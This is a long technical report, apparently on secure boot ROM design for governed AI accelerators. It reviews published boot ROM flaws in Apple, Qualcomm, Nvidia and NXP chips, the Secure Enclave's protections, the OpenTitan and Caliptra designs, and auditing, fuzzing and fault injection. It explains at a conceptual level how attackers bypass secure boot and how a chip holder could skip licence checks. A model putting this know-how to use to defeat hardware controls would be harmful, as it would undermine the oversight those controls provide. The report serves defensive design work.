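A chip can limit the damage from errors like this with an IOMMU, a circuit between a device and main memory that lets the device reach only the areas it has been given. Apple calls its version DART. The A12 and A13 have one for the USB controller, but SecureROM ran it in bypass mode, which passes every request through unchanged. The faulty controller could therefore overwrite any part of the chip's internal working memory.

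The flaw therefore depended on both the controller's fault and the ROM's setting. Apple could not have repaired the controller with software, but it could have set the filter correctly in the ROM before production.

### Why the A11 and A14 escaped

The A11 isn't vulnerable because its USB driver, the part of the ROM that operates the controller, resets the address after every packet, so the controller's error can't build up. In the A14 and later chips, the ROM configures the filter correctly, which Paradigm Shift says makes the same vulnerability unexploitable. Even if the controller uses an address outside the permitted area, the filter blocks the write.

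The A12 and A13 had neither protection. Their newer ROM is immune to checkm8, but it no longer performed the manual reset, which was the only thing that had kept the controller's fault harmless in the A11. The reset may have been ordinary housekeeping rather than a security measure, in which case an engineer tidying the driver for the A12 would have had no reason to keep it.

Rewriting a ROM after a break risks removing unrecognized protections along with the known flaw. Years of use and attack have tested the rest of the old code, and some of its odd-looking lines may protect against faults that nobody has identified. Nvidia's X1+ had a milder version of this problem, since its rewritten ROM soon needed patches for new mistakes.

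Apple had good reason to change the ROM, because checkm8 worked on hundreds of millions of devices and the A12 closed the flaw. But revising the silicon does not by itself make a chip safe again. A designer who revises a ROM needs to know what each removed line did, and would be wise to switch on every memory filter the hardware offers, even when no known bug requires it. The filter is the easier of the two protections to rely on because it works against faults that nobody has found yet.

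### What the Secure Enclave kept back

Before 2013, control of an iPhone's boot ROM quickly gave an attacker the owner's data. The hacker George Hotz published a ROM exploit for the iPhone 3GS and iPhone 4 in 2010, and Trail of Bits used it in 2013 to reach user data by trying every possible passcode. axi0mX said that checkm8 also let an attacker recover the PIN very quickly and read everything on phones without a Secure Enclave, such as the iPhone 5 and 5c.

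Apple introduced the Secure Enclave with the iPhone 5s. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes it as a separate processor on the same chip, with its own operating system, sepOS. It starts from its own boot ROM, which checks the signature on sepOS before running it. Apple encrypts the enclave's working memory and isolates it from the main processor. TU Graz's lecture slides *iOS Platform Security* (2026) describe a mailbox through which the main processor can send requests to the enclave.

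The enclave's most important secret is a random number called the UID, different in every device. Starting with the A9, the enclave generates this number itself during manufacture and writes it to fuses, so neither Apple nor its suppliers ever see it. Software in the enclave can make the encryption hardware use keys derived from the UID, but can't read those keys.

Decrypting passcode-protected files requires both the passcode and the UID, which stays in the phone, so a thief who copies the phone's storage to a fast computer can't test passcodes there. Every guess has to go through the enclave, which counts attempts and imposes longer delays after failures. checkm8 lets the thief choose the software that sends the guesses, but it doesn't remove the count or the delays. CERT concluded that an attacker without the PIN or fingerprint could not access what the enclave protects.

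Apple's designers had expected somebody to break the main ROM. Trail of Bits cites a 2016 talk in which Apple explained that turning on the processor's debugging features forces the enclave to change the UID key. After that, nobody, including the owner, can decrypt the user's data on that phone.

The protection had limits. Some files, such as those an app needs before the first unlock, don't depend on the passcode, and an attacker who controls the main processor has a much better chance of reading them. If someone tampers with a phone left in a hotel room and the owner enters the passcode without restarting it first, the altered software can send the contents elsewhere. axi0mX described this case but thought it unlikely. A four-digit or six-digit passcode also offers little protection if an attacker finds any way to speed up guessing, so Trail of Bits recommended long passcodes with letters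 as well as digits.

### Later weaknesses, and what Apple could still change

The enclave also has a permanent boot ROM. In 2020 the Chinese security team Pangu announced a flaw in it on some of the chips that checkm8 affects. At start-up, iBoot assigns the enclave its memory, and the main processor then sends it the sepOS image to check. An attacker who has used checkm8 controls both steps, so the enclave's ROM must resist attacks by the main processor from the first instruction the enclave runs.

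The enclaves in affected chips also differ in strength. The table shows the features Apple lists for each chip alongside the published flaws in its main ROM.

| Processor | Exploit of the main boot ROM | Storage used by the enclave | Protections new in this chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A8, A9 | checkm8 | Ordinary rewritable memory chip | Power-analysis defences (A9) |
| A10 | checkm8 | Ordinary rewritable memory chip | Lockable seed bits; keys tied to the sepOS version |
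| A11 | checkm8 | Ordinary rewritable memory chip | Replay protection for the enclave's working memory |
| A12 | usbliter8 | Secure Storage Component | Dedicated storage chip; passcode keys locked in DFU mode |
| A13 | usbliter8 | Secure Storage Component | Boot Monitor |
| A14 and later | usbliter8 does not work | Second-generation Secure Storage Component | Second-generation storage as standard |

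A seed bit is an extra input to the calculation that turns the UID into a key. Only one value of the bit produces the keys for passcode-protected data. When the enclave locks the bit at the other value, even correct software with the correct passcode can't produce those keys until the next restart.

Apple's *Protecting keys in alternate boot modes* explains that iOS 13.1, released the same month checkm8 appeared, introduced an additional seed bit on devices with an A10 or later. This bit makes all user data unreadable when someone starts the device in diagnostics mode. The update did not repair the ROM, and it covered diagnostics mode rather than DFU. But it put a new restriction on chips Apple had already sold, which was possible because the hardware had locks that software could later assign to new purposes.

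Jailbreakers, who modify their phones to run unapproved software, ran into similar restrictions. *palera1n*, a jailbreak tool for the checkm8 chips, supports iOS 15 and later. Its instructions require owners of A11 phones to turn off the passcode while the phone is jailbroken, and on iOS 16 they have to reset the phone first. This is probably because Apple's updated enclave software does not handle passcode-protected data after this kind of start. Owners can still run any software they like on the main processor, but they have to give up the enclave's protection.

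Apple could also replace part of the system without changing the processor. From the A12 onwards, the enclave works with the Secure Storage Component, a separate chip with its own ROM and its own key. In autumn 2020 Apple began fitting a second-generation version, including in new products with the older A12 and A13. The newer version enforces the limit on passcode attempts itself. When the enclave submits a guess, the component adds one to its counter before checking the guess, so cutting the power after a wrong answer doesn't restore the attempt. If the count goes over the limit, the component erases the material needed to unlock the data.

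On chips from the A10 onwards, some Secure Enclave keys depend on a hash of the running sepOS, so an altered sepOS gets different keys and can't open existing data. Before the A13, the enclave's boot ROM supplied that hash, so an attacker who controlled the ROM could supply a false one. On the A13 and later, separate hardware called the Boot Monitor resets the enclave's processor, computes the hash itself, allows the new code to run and then starts it. Apple says this is meant to preserve the link between the keys and sepOS even if the enclave's boot ROM has a vulnerability.

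### What nobody has demonstrated with usbliter8

According to Elcomsoft, Paradigm Shift's published exploit lets an attacker switch on the A12 processor's debugging interface and start a modified bootloader. Elcomsoft does not list access to the Secure Enclave among the exploit's capabilities.

The A12 also has a defence that should apply here, based on a set of hardware flags called the Boot Progress Register, which record the modes the device has entered. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* states that on the A12 and later, the boot ROM sets the DFU flag before it enters DFU mode. Apple's security glossary states that a flag cannot be cleared once it is set. On the A12, the enclave's ROM then locks the passcode seed bit. Since usbliter8 works only in DFU mode, the flag is already set when the attacker takes control, and passcode-protected data should stay out of reach even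 if the attacker knows the passcode.

Apple designed the lock to work that way, but the published accounts of usbliter8 don't show anyone testing it on a phone they had broken into. Elcomsoft, which sells data-extraction software to investigators, has a commercial reason to try. In July 2026 it published additions that made the A12 exploit more useful and said it was working to build usbliter8 into its products, but it made no claim about the enclave. Its additions did not cover the A13 or the watch chips. Paradigm Shift's exploit also leaves out the A12X and A12Z iPad chips, although Elcomsoft counts them as affected.

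Less than four months without a reported break of the enclave isn't strong evidence that it is safe. On the day checkm8 came out, Trail of Bits wrote that it was unclear how much access the exploit gave to the enclave, and the Pangu flaw came only the following year. However, the A12 and A13 enclaves have protections that the checkm8 chips lacked, so the risk may be lower than that history suggests.

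### Separate secrets and separate control

The Secure Enclave, Apple's second root of trust, protected its secrets well, so thieves who used checkm8 mostly could not get the owner's data. But the enclave had little control over what the main processor ran, so owners could use the flaw to run unapproved software, and years later they still can on the same phones.

The holder of a governed AI chip is in the same position as an iPhone's owner, which limits how far the iPhone result carries over. Under Petrie's licensing design, a holder with a boot ROM exploit could load firmware that omits the licence check and the countdown. If the designer moves the regulator's key and the counter into a second root of trust, the holder can no longer reset the allowance, but the altered firmware can still skip checking whether any of it is left.

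The enclave can stop a thief from reading the data because it withholds the keys. An AI chip's second root must likewise control something the chip's holder needs. It could control a hardware gate that stops the computing units unless the second root keeps renewing its authorization, and that the main processor cannot open. Encryption can be enough to protect someone else's model, because the chip can keep the weights unreadable unless the second root authorizes access, but it does not stop a holder from training a new model on their own data.

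Attestation is closer to the iPhone case, since it depends on a secret key. If the second root holds the signing key and measures the main firmware itself, a chip holder who breaks the main ROM can't produce a valid report that describes firmware other than what is running. Apple's DFU flag is a simple way to get one reliable fact from a ROM that may soon be compromised. The ROM sets the flag before it accepts any outside data and cannot clear it afterwards. A governed chip could stop signing reports and accepting licences while such a flag is set. This would not help against a flaw in the normal start-up path, which an attacker can reach without entering recovery mode.

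The two roots also have to be independent in practice. If both ROMs use the same USB or image-reading code, one error in that code may compromise both. The same error appeared in both SecureROM and iBoot, for example.

A second root also adds another ROM that nobody can patch, and the Pangu flaw shows that this ROM can be flawed too. But an attacker then needs two flaws instead of one, and on a chip with something like the Boot Monitor, control of the second ROM may still not yield the keys. That is a considerable gain from a circuit much smaller than the processor it guards, provided the circuit can also stop that processor from working.

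## Deciding what code belongs in ROM

The designer first decides which functions to put in the ROM and which to leave to the first mutable stage. The flaws found so far help show which functions cause trouble. The Tegra X1 flaw, both Apple flaws, and a flaw in Qualcomm's chips that became public in 2026 all came from recovery code.

### The Qualcomm flaw of 2026

Qualcomm makes processors and modems for phones, cars and industrial equipment. In March 2025 two researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky reported a flaw, now catalogued as CVE-2026-25262, in the boot ROM of seven Qualcomm chip series. They presented it at the Black Hat Asia 2026 security conference.

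Kaspersky's *Qualcomm vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in Emergency Download Mode, Qualcomm's recovery mode. In this mode, a computer connected by USB sends the phone a signed repair program in pieces, using a protocol called Sahara. Qualcomm put the Sahara code in the ROM, so it runs before there is an operating system or any access control.

Each piece has a size and a destination in memory, and the ROM should reject it if either is out of bounds. In *Qualcomm BootROM*, Kozlov and Anufrienko traced the flaw to a test that joined two conditions with "and" where it needed "or". A piece above a certain size escaped the check on its destination, so an attacker could write any data anywhere in memory. Qualcomm could probably have fixed this before manufacture by changing one logical operator.

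Kaspersky ICS CERT's advisory *KLCERT-25-012* (2026) warns that an attacker can bypass secure boot and run any code with the highest privileges. It rates the attack as highly complex and says it requires physical access, but Kaspersky (2026) told the press that an attacker needs only a few minutes with the device. Both claims can be true if most of the difficulty is in developing the method.

The affected chips are the MDM9x07, MDM9x45, MDM9x65 and SDX50 modems and the MSM8909, MSM8916 and MSM8952 phone processors. The researchers worked mainly on the MDM9207, which is in payment terminals, health monitors, logistics trackers and industrial equipment. The MSM8916 is in many budget phones, and carmakers use the SDX50 in control units. Kaspersky warned that other Qualcomm chips might have the flaw too.

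Qualcomm acknowledged the report in April 2025 and listed the flaw in its May 2026 security bulletin. It couldn't fix existing chips but promised to leave the flaw out of future ones. Kaspersky advised owners to keep physical control of their devices, use authorised repair shops and watch for signs of compromise, such as a device heating up when idle. Kozlov and Anufrienko's slides recommend replacing the chip, but none of this advice helps when the person holding the device is the attacker.

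Accounts differ on whether an attacker's code can survive a restart. ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, told firms there in a summary of the Qualcomm bulletin that the flaw allows "deep firmware-level persistence". Kaspersky's researchers could not confirm that malicious code stays on the device once it loses power. Anufrienko warned that a compromised device can pretend to restart, so only a complete loss of power guarantees a clean start. The same trick could deceive a regulator who tried to restart a governed chip remotely.

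Kozlov and Anufrienko then found a second weakness, outside the recovery code. The MDM9207 has a separate modem processor with its own boot ROM, which is supposed to be unreadable and to run only signed code. After taking control of the main processor, they replaced Qualcomm's next bootloader with their own program and used it to read the modem's ROM. That ROM checks certificates at a normal start, but its warm-boot feature, for restarting without a full power cycle, can skip the check. Either a fuse or a register can enable this bypass. The main processor can write to the register, so anyone who controls that processor can run unsigned code on the modem.

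They also found a way to make the chip return false values for its fuses. A designer who relies on fuses for security settings therefore also has to protect the fuse-reading circuit from software.

### Where the known flaws were

The modem flaw is one of several exceptions to the pattern. Delugré and Arce (2017), of the security company Quarkslab, described two others in the secure boot of NXP Semiconductors' i.MX processors for embedded equipment, which affected 12 processor families. GCVE's *CVE-2017-7936* (2017) records an overflow in the serial download protocol, which is NXP's recovery mode. GCVE's *CVE-2017-7932* (2017) records a flaw in the certificate check that allowed an unsigned image to get past the ROM with a specially crafted certificate.

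| Chip | Faulty part of the boot ROM | In recovery code? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Tegra X1 | Replies to routine USB requests | Yes |
| Nvidia Tegra X2 | USB recovery mode | Yes |
| Nvidia Tegra X2 | Factory test loader, which a voltage fault can switch back on | No |
| Apple A5 to A11 (checkm8) | USB data buffer in DFU mode | Yes |
| Apple A12 and A13 (usbliter8) | USB controller and its memory filter in DFU mode | Yes |
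| Apple Secure Enclave, some checkm8 chips | Start-up exchange with the main processor | No |
| Qualcomm, seven series | Check on incoming pieces of a program | Yes |
| Qualcomm MDM9207 modem | Warm-boot path that can skip the certificate check | No |
| NXP i.MX | Serial download protocol | Yes |
| NXP i.MX | Certificate check | No |

Six of the ten flaws were in recovery code. That somewhat overstates recovery code's share of the danger, because researchers concentrate on phones and consoles, which have a USB port anyone can reach. A data-centre accelerator may have no such port, in which case attackers would look elsewhere.

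Removing recovery code alone might gain a designer little. Every NXP i.MX model with the recovery flaw also had the certificate flaw, and the i.MX 28 and i.MX 7 had only the certificate flaw, so secure boot on all of them would still have failed without the recovery code.

In every row except the X2's test loader, the ROM acted on outside data or settings before authenticating them. Designers can ask whether code does this, which is a more general test than whether it belongs to recovery mode. Recovery code does badly on this test because it exists to accept data from whoever connects a cable, usually over USB, a complicated protocol.

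### What has to stay and what can move

The code that decides which public key to trust has to be in ROM, because the first mutable stage can't verify itself. The keys can be stored elsewhere. An earlier version of OpenTitan built the maker's public keys into the ROM, but a later version moved them to fuses, which lets the factory load different keys without a new ROM. Each key also has a type, and a finished chip rejects keys meant for testing or development.

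Keys for later software can move to the first mutable stage. OpenTitan does this with the owner's keys, while Caliptra's ROM checks the owner's signature itself. Caliptra's approach protects that check from flaws in the first mutable stage, but it adds permanent code to the ROM.

The ROM needs only enough hashing and signature-checking code to verify the first mutable stage, since later stages can bring their own. The certificate flaw in the i.MX shows that security code can itself be the weak point. NXP's ROM reads public keys from X.509 certificates, a flexible format that takes a lot of code to interpret. According to Delugré and Arce, it also executes a file of commands that comes with the image. *Shining New Light on an Old ROM Vulnerability* (Szymaniak, 2022) showed that tampering with this command file and with the chip's configuration data could bypass secure boot on older versions,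 a flaw NXP had already dealt with in 2017. A format that gives each field a fixed position and size takes less code to interpret, which leaves less room for mistakes.

A fixed layout, however, becomes as permanent as the ROM. OpenTitan's *ROM* notes that each ROM version supports only one version of the structures it reads, so the designers have to leave space for later stages to use. The choice of algorithm is permanent too. OpenTitan's earlier ROM checked RSA signatures, which a large quantum computer could forge, and only a new ROM could add the quantum-resistant check. Caliptra's ROM contains two quantum-resistant algorithms, and a fuse selects between them. Including both protects against a weakness in one of them but adds code to review.

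**Setting up memory filters.** Filters have to be working before the ROM accepts any outside data, so the first mutable stage is too late to set them up. But a mistake in the ROM's settings is permanent. On the A12 and A13, for example, the ROM left the USB filter in bypass mode. Hardware that starts with everything blocked is safer, because the ROM only has to open what it needs. OpenTitan's hardware does this for code at power-on, and its ROM then makes working memory readable and writable but not executable, according to the *Mask ROM Specification*. On the Tegra X1, non-executable working memory would have stopped attackers from running a program they had sent over USB, although they might still have found a way to misuse the ROM's own instructions. Rules for devices that the ROM never uses can wait for the first mutable stage.

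The ROM needs a driver, the code that operates a piece of hardware, for whatever holds or delivers the first mutable stage, and ideally no others. Each additional boot source adds another driver to the ROM. If the designer has a choice, a simple bus such as SPI, which many boards use to connect flash memory chips, is preferable to USB. Network, display and other storage drivers can all move to mutable code.

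**Device identity.** Attestation also requires the ROM or dedicated hardware to measure the first mutable stage and derive its key, since that stage can't reliably measure itself. Generating certificates fits better in mutable code, because it involves key generation, signing and a good deal of formatting, and outside parties may want the format to change.

Caliptra does all of this in ROM for the first mutable stage. OpenTitan's ROM only derives the first root key, inside a hardware key manager that hides the value from software, and ROM_EXT does the rest. A small immutable part of ROM_EXT checks the chip's identity key against a certificate issued at manufacture, and then the updatable part adds further certificates. OpenTitan's division seems better for most purposes, provided the hardware hides the key, because mistakes in certificate formatting can be repaired.

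### What it costs to move the recovery loader out

A recovery loader in ROM still works when the chip's mutable firmware is damaged. If the loader is in the first mutable stage instead, an interrupted update or worn-out memory can damage that stage and leave the chip unable to accept replacement firmware. The maker may then have to scrap an expensive accelerator.

Keeping two copies of the first mutable stage, as OpenTitan does, handles most of these cases. Two copies don't help if the maker signs a faulty version and installs it in both places, so the update process should keep the old copy until the new one has started successfully.

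The factory has a similar problem, because a new chip's flash memory is blank. If the flash is a separate chip, the factory can write to it before assembly, and a technician can later rewrite it with an external programmer or through the server's management controller, a small computer that runs independently of the main processor. None of these methods requires recovery code in the processor's ROM. A separate flash chip is probably the best arrangement for a server accelerator. The holder can also rewrite the flash, but the ROM still checks the signature of its contents.

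Chips with built-in flash need a way to write to it, and OpenTitan uses a very limited loader in ROM. OpenTitan's *Bootstrap Protocol* lets an ordinary flash programmer connect over SPI when someone sets certain pins on the chip. The loader doesn't check who is connecting or what they send, because it only writes the data to flash. The chip then resets, and the ROM checks the new contents as usual before running anything. By contrast, the recovery modes in the Tegra X1 and the Qualcomm chips load a program into working memory and run it there.

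The loader ignores every command until it receives one to erase the flash, and read requests return only a fixed value. After the erase, it accepts commands to erase, write or reset and checks each address. This ROM code handles untrusted input, so it could still have bugs, but a USB loader would need much more code. The remaining attack in OpenTitan's threat model is to erase the chip, which would force the owner to load valid firmware again. This is tolerable for a governed chip, because an erased chip can't do any prohibited computing.

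OpenTitan can also disable the loader with a fuse. This is worth doing once the factory has finished with the loader, but leaving the code out of ROM is safer, as the voltage attack on the Tegra X2's test loader showed.

A maker therefore has to weigh scrapping a few chips against the risk of a flaw that could affect all of them. A loader in ROM is easier to justify for a phone, because owners expect a repair shop to revive a dead device. The case for moving the loader out of ROM is much stronger for a governed AI chip, because the chip is in a rack with a management controller beside it and its holder may be the attacker.

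### OpenTitan's ROM and ROM_EXT

Besides checking the signature, OpenTitan's ROM sets up memory and starts a watchdog, a timer that resets the chip if start-up stalls. It also prepares the flash and a serial line for error messages, and checks the bootstrap pins. If neither copy of ROM_EXT passes, the ROM disables the cryptographic hardware, closes access to flash, scrambles working memory and waits for a reset. In NXP's design, a failed start can instead put the processor into recovery mode, so an attacker can trigger that mode by damaging the stored image.

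ROM_EXT contains the more capable recovery loader. OpenTitan's *ROM_EXT Rescue Protocol* lets an owner without working firmware connect over a serial line, upload a new image, read the boot log or transfer the chip to a new owner. It accepts all commands unless the owner limits them. A flaw in this loader would be serious because ROM_EXT works with both the maker's and the owner's keys, but the maker could fix it with a signed update.

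This division assumes that ROM_EXT is in flash on the same chip. AI accelerators use advanced manufacturing processes, which may not offer built-in flash. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* proposes a different division for larger chips made with such processes. A base ROM, identical in every chip, contains the code for signature checks and other security functions. A separate, patchable ROM contains what a particular chip needs to reach its external flash, such as clock and voltage settings. Vendor-specific code belongs in the external flash unless it must run earlier. New security functions start in the patchable ROM, and designers move them into the base ROM only after testing.

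OpenTitan justifies an unpatchable base ROM by requiring it to be fully verified and free of bugs. No designer can guarantee that, but a ROM that many chips share gets more scrutiny than one written for a single product.

OpenTitan is the easiest of the three designs to review because its code and design documents are public. But the documents are not always consistent. The ROM specification still lists RSA keys, which the current secure boot description replaces, so a reviewer has to find out which version a particular chip contains. The OpenTitan project also wants vendors to publish their own ROM code, but a vendor could decline.

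### Caliptra's ROM, first mutable code and runtime

Caliptra's ROM does more than OpenTitan's. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the ROM specification for version 2.1, the ROM receives the firmware package through a mailbox, an area of memory it shares with the rest of the chip. Only the package's header is signed, and it contains a hash of the table of contents. The table of contents lists hashes of the first mutable code and of the runtime firmware, which provides services to the rest of the chip. The ROM can therefore authenticate both without a separate signature for each. It also certifies the first mutable code.

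The ROM also has jobs that matter mostly in the factory. When the chip is in its manufacturing state, the ROM can generate the seed of the chip's unique secret from its own random numbers and write it to fuses. It also handles requests to open the debugging interface. On a finished chip, it replies with the device's identifier and a fresh random number, and the requester must return an authorisation token. These functions have to work before any firmware is on the chip, which is a good reason to put them in ROM. But they remain there after the chip ships, as the Tegra X2's test loader did, so a reviewer should examine them as closely as the signature check.

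The specification has separate sequences for power-on, warm reset, firmware update and unexpected reset, and the ROM derives keys only at power-on. Each added sequence is another place where a check might be missing, as one was in the warm-boot path of Qualcomm's modem.

Most recovery work happens outside the Caliptra core. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* assigns recovery to a second processor, the control unit, and chip makers adapt that unit's firmware to their own products. The control unit has its own boot ROM, which can also include a recovery service. In CHIPS Alliance's *ROM I3C Services*, this ROM can accept replacement ownership data from the board's management controller over I3C, a two-wire bus between chips, and a platform can disable all such services.

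CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification* describes Caliptra using the recovery interface at every ordinary start, not only in emergencies, to load the control unit's firmware and a signed list of firmware for the rest of the chip. By then Caliptra is running its updatable runtime firmware, so the maker can fix mistakes in how that firmware handles the data. But if a chip receives its firmware from outside, its maker can't turn the interface off after manufacture, because the chip needs it at every start.

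Caliptra's ROM code and specification are public, but how a particular AI chip uses them usually isn't, because the maker chooses the control unit's settings, the fuse hardware and the connections to the mailbox. A regulator would need to see those parts as well before relying on Caliptra in a governed chip.

### Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the most relevant example and the hardest to examine. The clearest public description of how they start is *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a Linux kernel document written for developers of the Linux driver and described as subject to change.

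On the older Ampere GPUs, the driver extracted code from the card's start-up firmware and managed several verification stages on different internal processors. Since the Hopper generation, a dedicated security processor, the FSP, does most of this. It starts from immutable ROM at power-on, independently of the server's main processor, and finishes its own secure boot before the driver loads.

The driver then sends the FSP one message. It gives the location in the server's memory of a piece of firmware called FMC, together with a hash, a public key, a signature and start-up settings. The FSP checks FMC and runs it, and FMC checks and loads GSP-RM, the main management firmware. (Caliptra uses the same abbreviation for its first mutable code, but Nvidia's FMC is not the first replaceable code if, as seems likely, the FSP loads updatable firmware of its own.)

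In this arrangement, the holder's server supplies both the firmware and the key that verifies it. Anyone can generate a key and sign firmware with it, so the check is meaningful only if the FSP compares the key with a value already inside the GPU. Nvidia presumably does this, perhaps with a hash in fuses as in Caliptra, but the kernel documentation doesn't describe that step.

The FSP also accepts requests to read or change settings, including those for error correction, confidential computing and the links between GPUs, without a firmware update. Some changes persist after a restart. The documentation doesn't specify who may authorise them, which would matter for a rule limiting how many GPUs can work together.

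The kernel documentation calls the FSP the GPU's "internal" root of trust, which implies there may be an external one. Server boards often have a separate security chip that controls access to the flash memory and checks its contents before the main chip starts. Such a chip can keep malware out of the flash and restore a good copy after a failed update, which reduces the need for a recovery loader in the GPU's ROM. The kernel documentation doesn't identify what controls the flash. A board-level chip offers less protection against whoever holds the hardware, since they can remove it or replace the flash, so the FSP's checks have to be sufficient without it.

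## Finding boot ROM flaws before manufacture

Unlike ordinary software, a boot ROM can't be corrected after release, so its developers have to find mistakes before the chips are made. They usually start with their own code review and an outside audit, then move on to fuzzing, formal proof and electrical fault injection before freezing the code. Caliptra, an open root of trust for data-centre chips, is a good example because its code, audit and later flaws are all public.

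### Code review

Engineers who review changes to a boot ROM's code need to know more than the programming language, because many of the worst mistakes look like correct code. The November 2026 *Mjolnir* study collected 34 security bugs that maintainers had fixed since April in Caliptra's core firmware, which includes the ROM. Fifteen were missing or faulty checks of permission, identity or signatures, or values that could change between a check and their use. A reviewer can spot such a bug only by knowing which callers the chip must distrust, so the team should write that down before the review starts.

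Reviewers can also err by removing code that looks redundant. OpenTitan's first mutable stage checks some values twice in a row. It also represents "true" and "false" by the numbers 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0. These differ in eight bits, so flipping one bit can't turn one into the other. An engineer who didn't know the reasons for these measures might simplify both, much as someone at Apple may have removed the address reset that had protected the A11, thinking it redundant. A comment beside each such line, explaining which attack it guards against, would help prevent this and take up no space in the finished ROM.

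### NCC Group's audit of Caliptra

The people who wrote a ROM tend to share its assumptions, so the next step is to pay outsiders to read it. Microsoft hired the security consultancy NCC Group to examine Caliptra in August and September 2023. NCC Group reviewed version 0.9 under the Open Compute Project's review programme for data-centre hardware (NCC Group, *Public Report*, 2023). According to *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023), two consultants spent 30 person-days on the ROM, the first mutable stage and the runtime firmware. They worked from the source code and consulted the hardware design when needed.

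They reported 26 findings, none of them critical. Two were high-risk, five medium, six low and thirteen informational. Seven concerned the ROM:

| Finding in the ROM | Risk |
|---|---|
| Another part of the chip could take over the hashing circuit during the firmware check | High |
| The ROM gave up its lock on that circuit too early | Medium |
| The compiler could remove instructions meant to erase data | Low |
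| A log entry could run past the end of the log | Low |
| Some critical functions lacked protection against electrical faults | Low |
| The ROM did not erase some data after an error | Informational |
| The ROM's test of its own contents left out one section | Informational |

The high-risk flaw could have let unsigned firmware run. The ROM shared a hashing circuit with the rest of the chip and had to lock it before use. It read one register to check whether the lock was held and a second to identify the holder. Ownership could change between the two reads, so the ROM could proceed as if it held the lock when another part of the chip did. It could then receive the hash of genuine firmware while it was about to run something else. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use race, and the early release of the lock made it easier to trigger.

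Caliptra's developers fixed both problems by moving the firmware check to a second hashing circuit that only Caliptra can reach. This was better than correcting the order of the reads because it removed the untrusted party from the check.

The log error was the only memory corruption the consultants found. In their example, the log had 1,024 bytes and each entry took 60. The ROM checked only that an entry began inside the log, so the eighteenth entry, starting at byte 1,020, passed the check and ran 56 bytes into the neighbouring memory. Kisliakov and colleagues credit Rust, the language of Caliptra's firmware, for the absence of other memory corruption. Rust blocks most errors of the kind that broke the Tegra X1, but programmers can switch off some of its checks in blocks marked "unsafe", and Caliptra's firmware had hundreds of these. The consultants did not have time to read them all, so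 they gave priority to those that outside input could reach.

In October 2023 the reviewers tested the repairs and found one more problem, which the developers also fixed. The summary describes every finding as fixed, but the detailed list marks one informational item as a risk the developers accepted.

In thirty person-days, the auditors found a flaw that could have defeated secure boot on every chip with that ROM, but that was too little time to rule out others. The result applies only to version 0.9, so a chip maker that integrates a later version needs an audit of the version it will manufacture.

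### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means feeding a program very large numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and observing how it behaves. It works well on code that reads outside data, such as a ROM's recovery mode. A fuzzer that varied the length field in USB requests would probably have crashed the Tegra X1's ROM quickly, because a single oversized request was enough to overwrite its return information.

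The two Apple flaws would have been harder to find. checkm8 needed an interrupted transfer and then a second entry into recovery mode, and on most of the affected chips the error had no visible effect without a separate memory leak. usbliter8 needed packets that ordinary USB controllers cannot send. A fuzzer connected to a software model of the chip's USB controller would have missed it, because the model would have handled short packets correctly and the real circuit did not. The team therefore has to fuzz the ROM together with a simulation of the circuit design. Fuzzers for processor designs already exist, and some compare the design's behaviour with that of a trusted reference model.

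A fuzzer also needs a way to recognise failure. Most fuzzers look for crashes, but a ROM that accepts the wrong firmware doesn't crash. So testers have to state a rule, such as "the processor never runs code whose hash the ROM has not approved", and check it after every input.

### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every input, including those that fuzzing misses. Engineers write a precise specification of what the code should do and use a proof tool to show that the code meets it in every case the specification allows. This takes so much work that teams usually prove only small, critical parts of the code.

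In 2021, Tao, Rastogi and colleagues presented DICE⋆ at USENIX Security. It is a formally verified boot component that implements DICE, the industry scheme behind Caliptra's attestation. The researchers proved that the code meets their formal specification of DICE, makes no memory errors, and doesn't reveal secrets through its timing or cache use. The proof also covers the code that creates certificates, which is easy to get wrong.

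Zhang and colleagues proved that PA-Boot, their protocol for computers with several processors, detects a swapped processor, an attacker who intercepts messages between processors, and a tampered certificate. The proof covers a mathematical model of the protocol, so a programmer could still introduce an error when turning the protocol into code.

Neither proof covers the USB and storage drivers that a ROM may need, which is where most of the known flaws were. Proof could help there too. Qualcomm's flaw came from an "and" that should have been an "or", and any attempt to prove that the loader never writes outside its permitted area would have failed because of that mistake. But every proof assumes something about the hardware. A proof that assumed memory stays the same between two reads would not have revealed Caliptra's hashing race. Anyone who relies on a verified ROM should therefore read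 the proof's assumptions as carefully as the theorem.

### Electrical faults

Correct code can still fail when an attacker disturbs the chip's power supply, as the attack on the Tegra X2's disabled test loader showed. NCC Group's consultants assessed Caliptra's defences against such attacks by reading the code.

Caliptra's main defence adds random delays around protected functions, which make a fault harder to time, and counts the calls to them. If a fault makes the processor skip a call, the count comes out wrong and the chip stops. Kisliakov and colleagues found several gaps. The defence protected only functions that a developer had marked, and the ROM's check against old firmware versions was not among them. It also didn't cover reading settings from fuses, so a well-timed fault might change the value the processor received. In the code for double-checking a value, the random delay came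 after both reads. The reads were therefore a fixed number of clock cycles apart, and an attacker who could disturb the first could also disturb the second.

The developers fixed the version check and the double-checking code. For the reads of stored settings, they treated the consultants' suggestions as opportunities for further hardening and opened tasks for some of them. The consultants compared adding such protections by hand to whack-a-mole. Software defences lower the success rate of each attempt, but somebody who owns the chip can keep trying. The consultants recommended adding hardware protection in a later revision, such as sensors that detect an abnormal voltage. This recommendation matters more for a governed AI chip than for a cloud provider's server, since the chip's holder may have years to experiment.

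Before manufacture, engineers can simulate faults by skipping each instruction in turn and checking whether unapproved code ever runs. This tests the logic of the defences, but not how easily an attacker can cause faults in the finished chip. To test that, the maker needs a laboratory to attack sample chips before mass production. Bittner and colleagues needed about eight hours of automated attempts for their first success against the X2, so the test is affordable. Fixing a flaw it finds costs more, because changing the ROM at that stage requires new masks.

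### The freeze

Before manufacture, the team stops changing the ROM code. Trusted Firmware-M's *RSE ROM Release 2024-04-08* (2024) is a public example of such a freeze. It contains the ROM of Arm's Runtime Security Engine, a root of trust for larger chips, with a dated version, a feature list and a list of known errata. Publishing the errata is good practice because a chip maker can then decide whether to build the ROM as it stands or wait.

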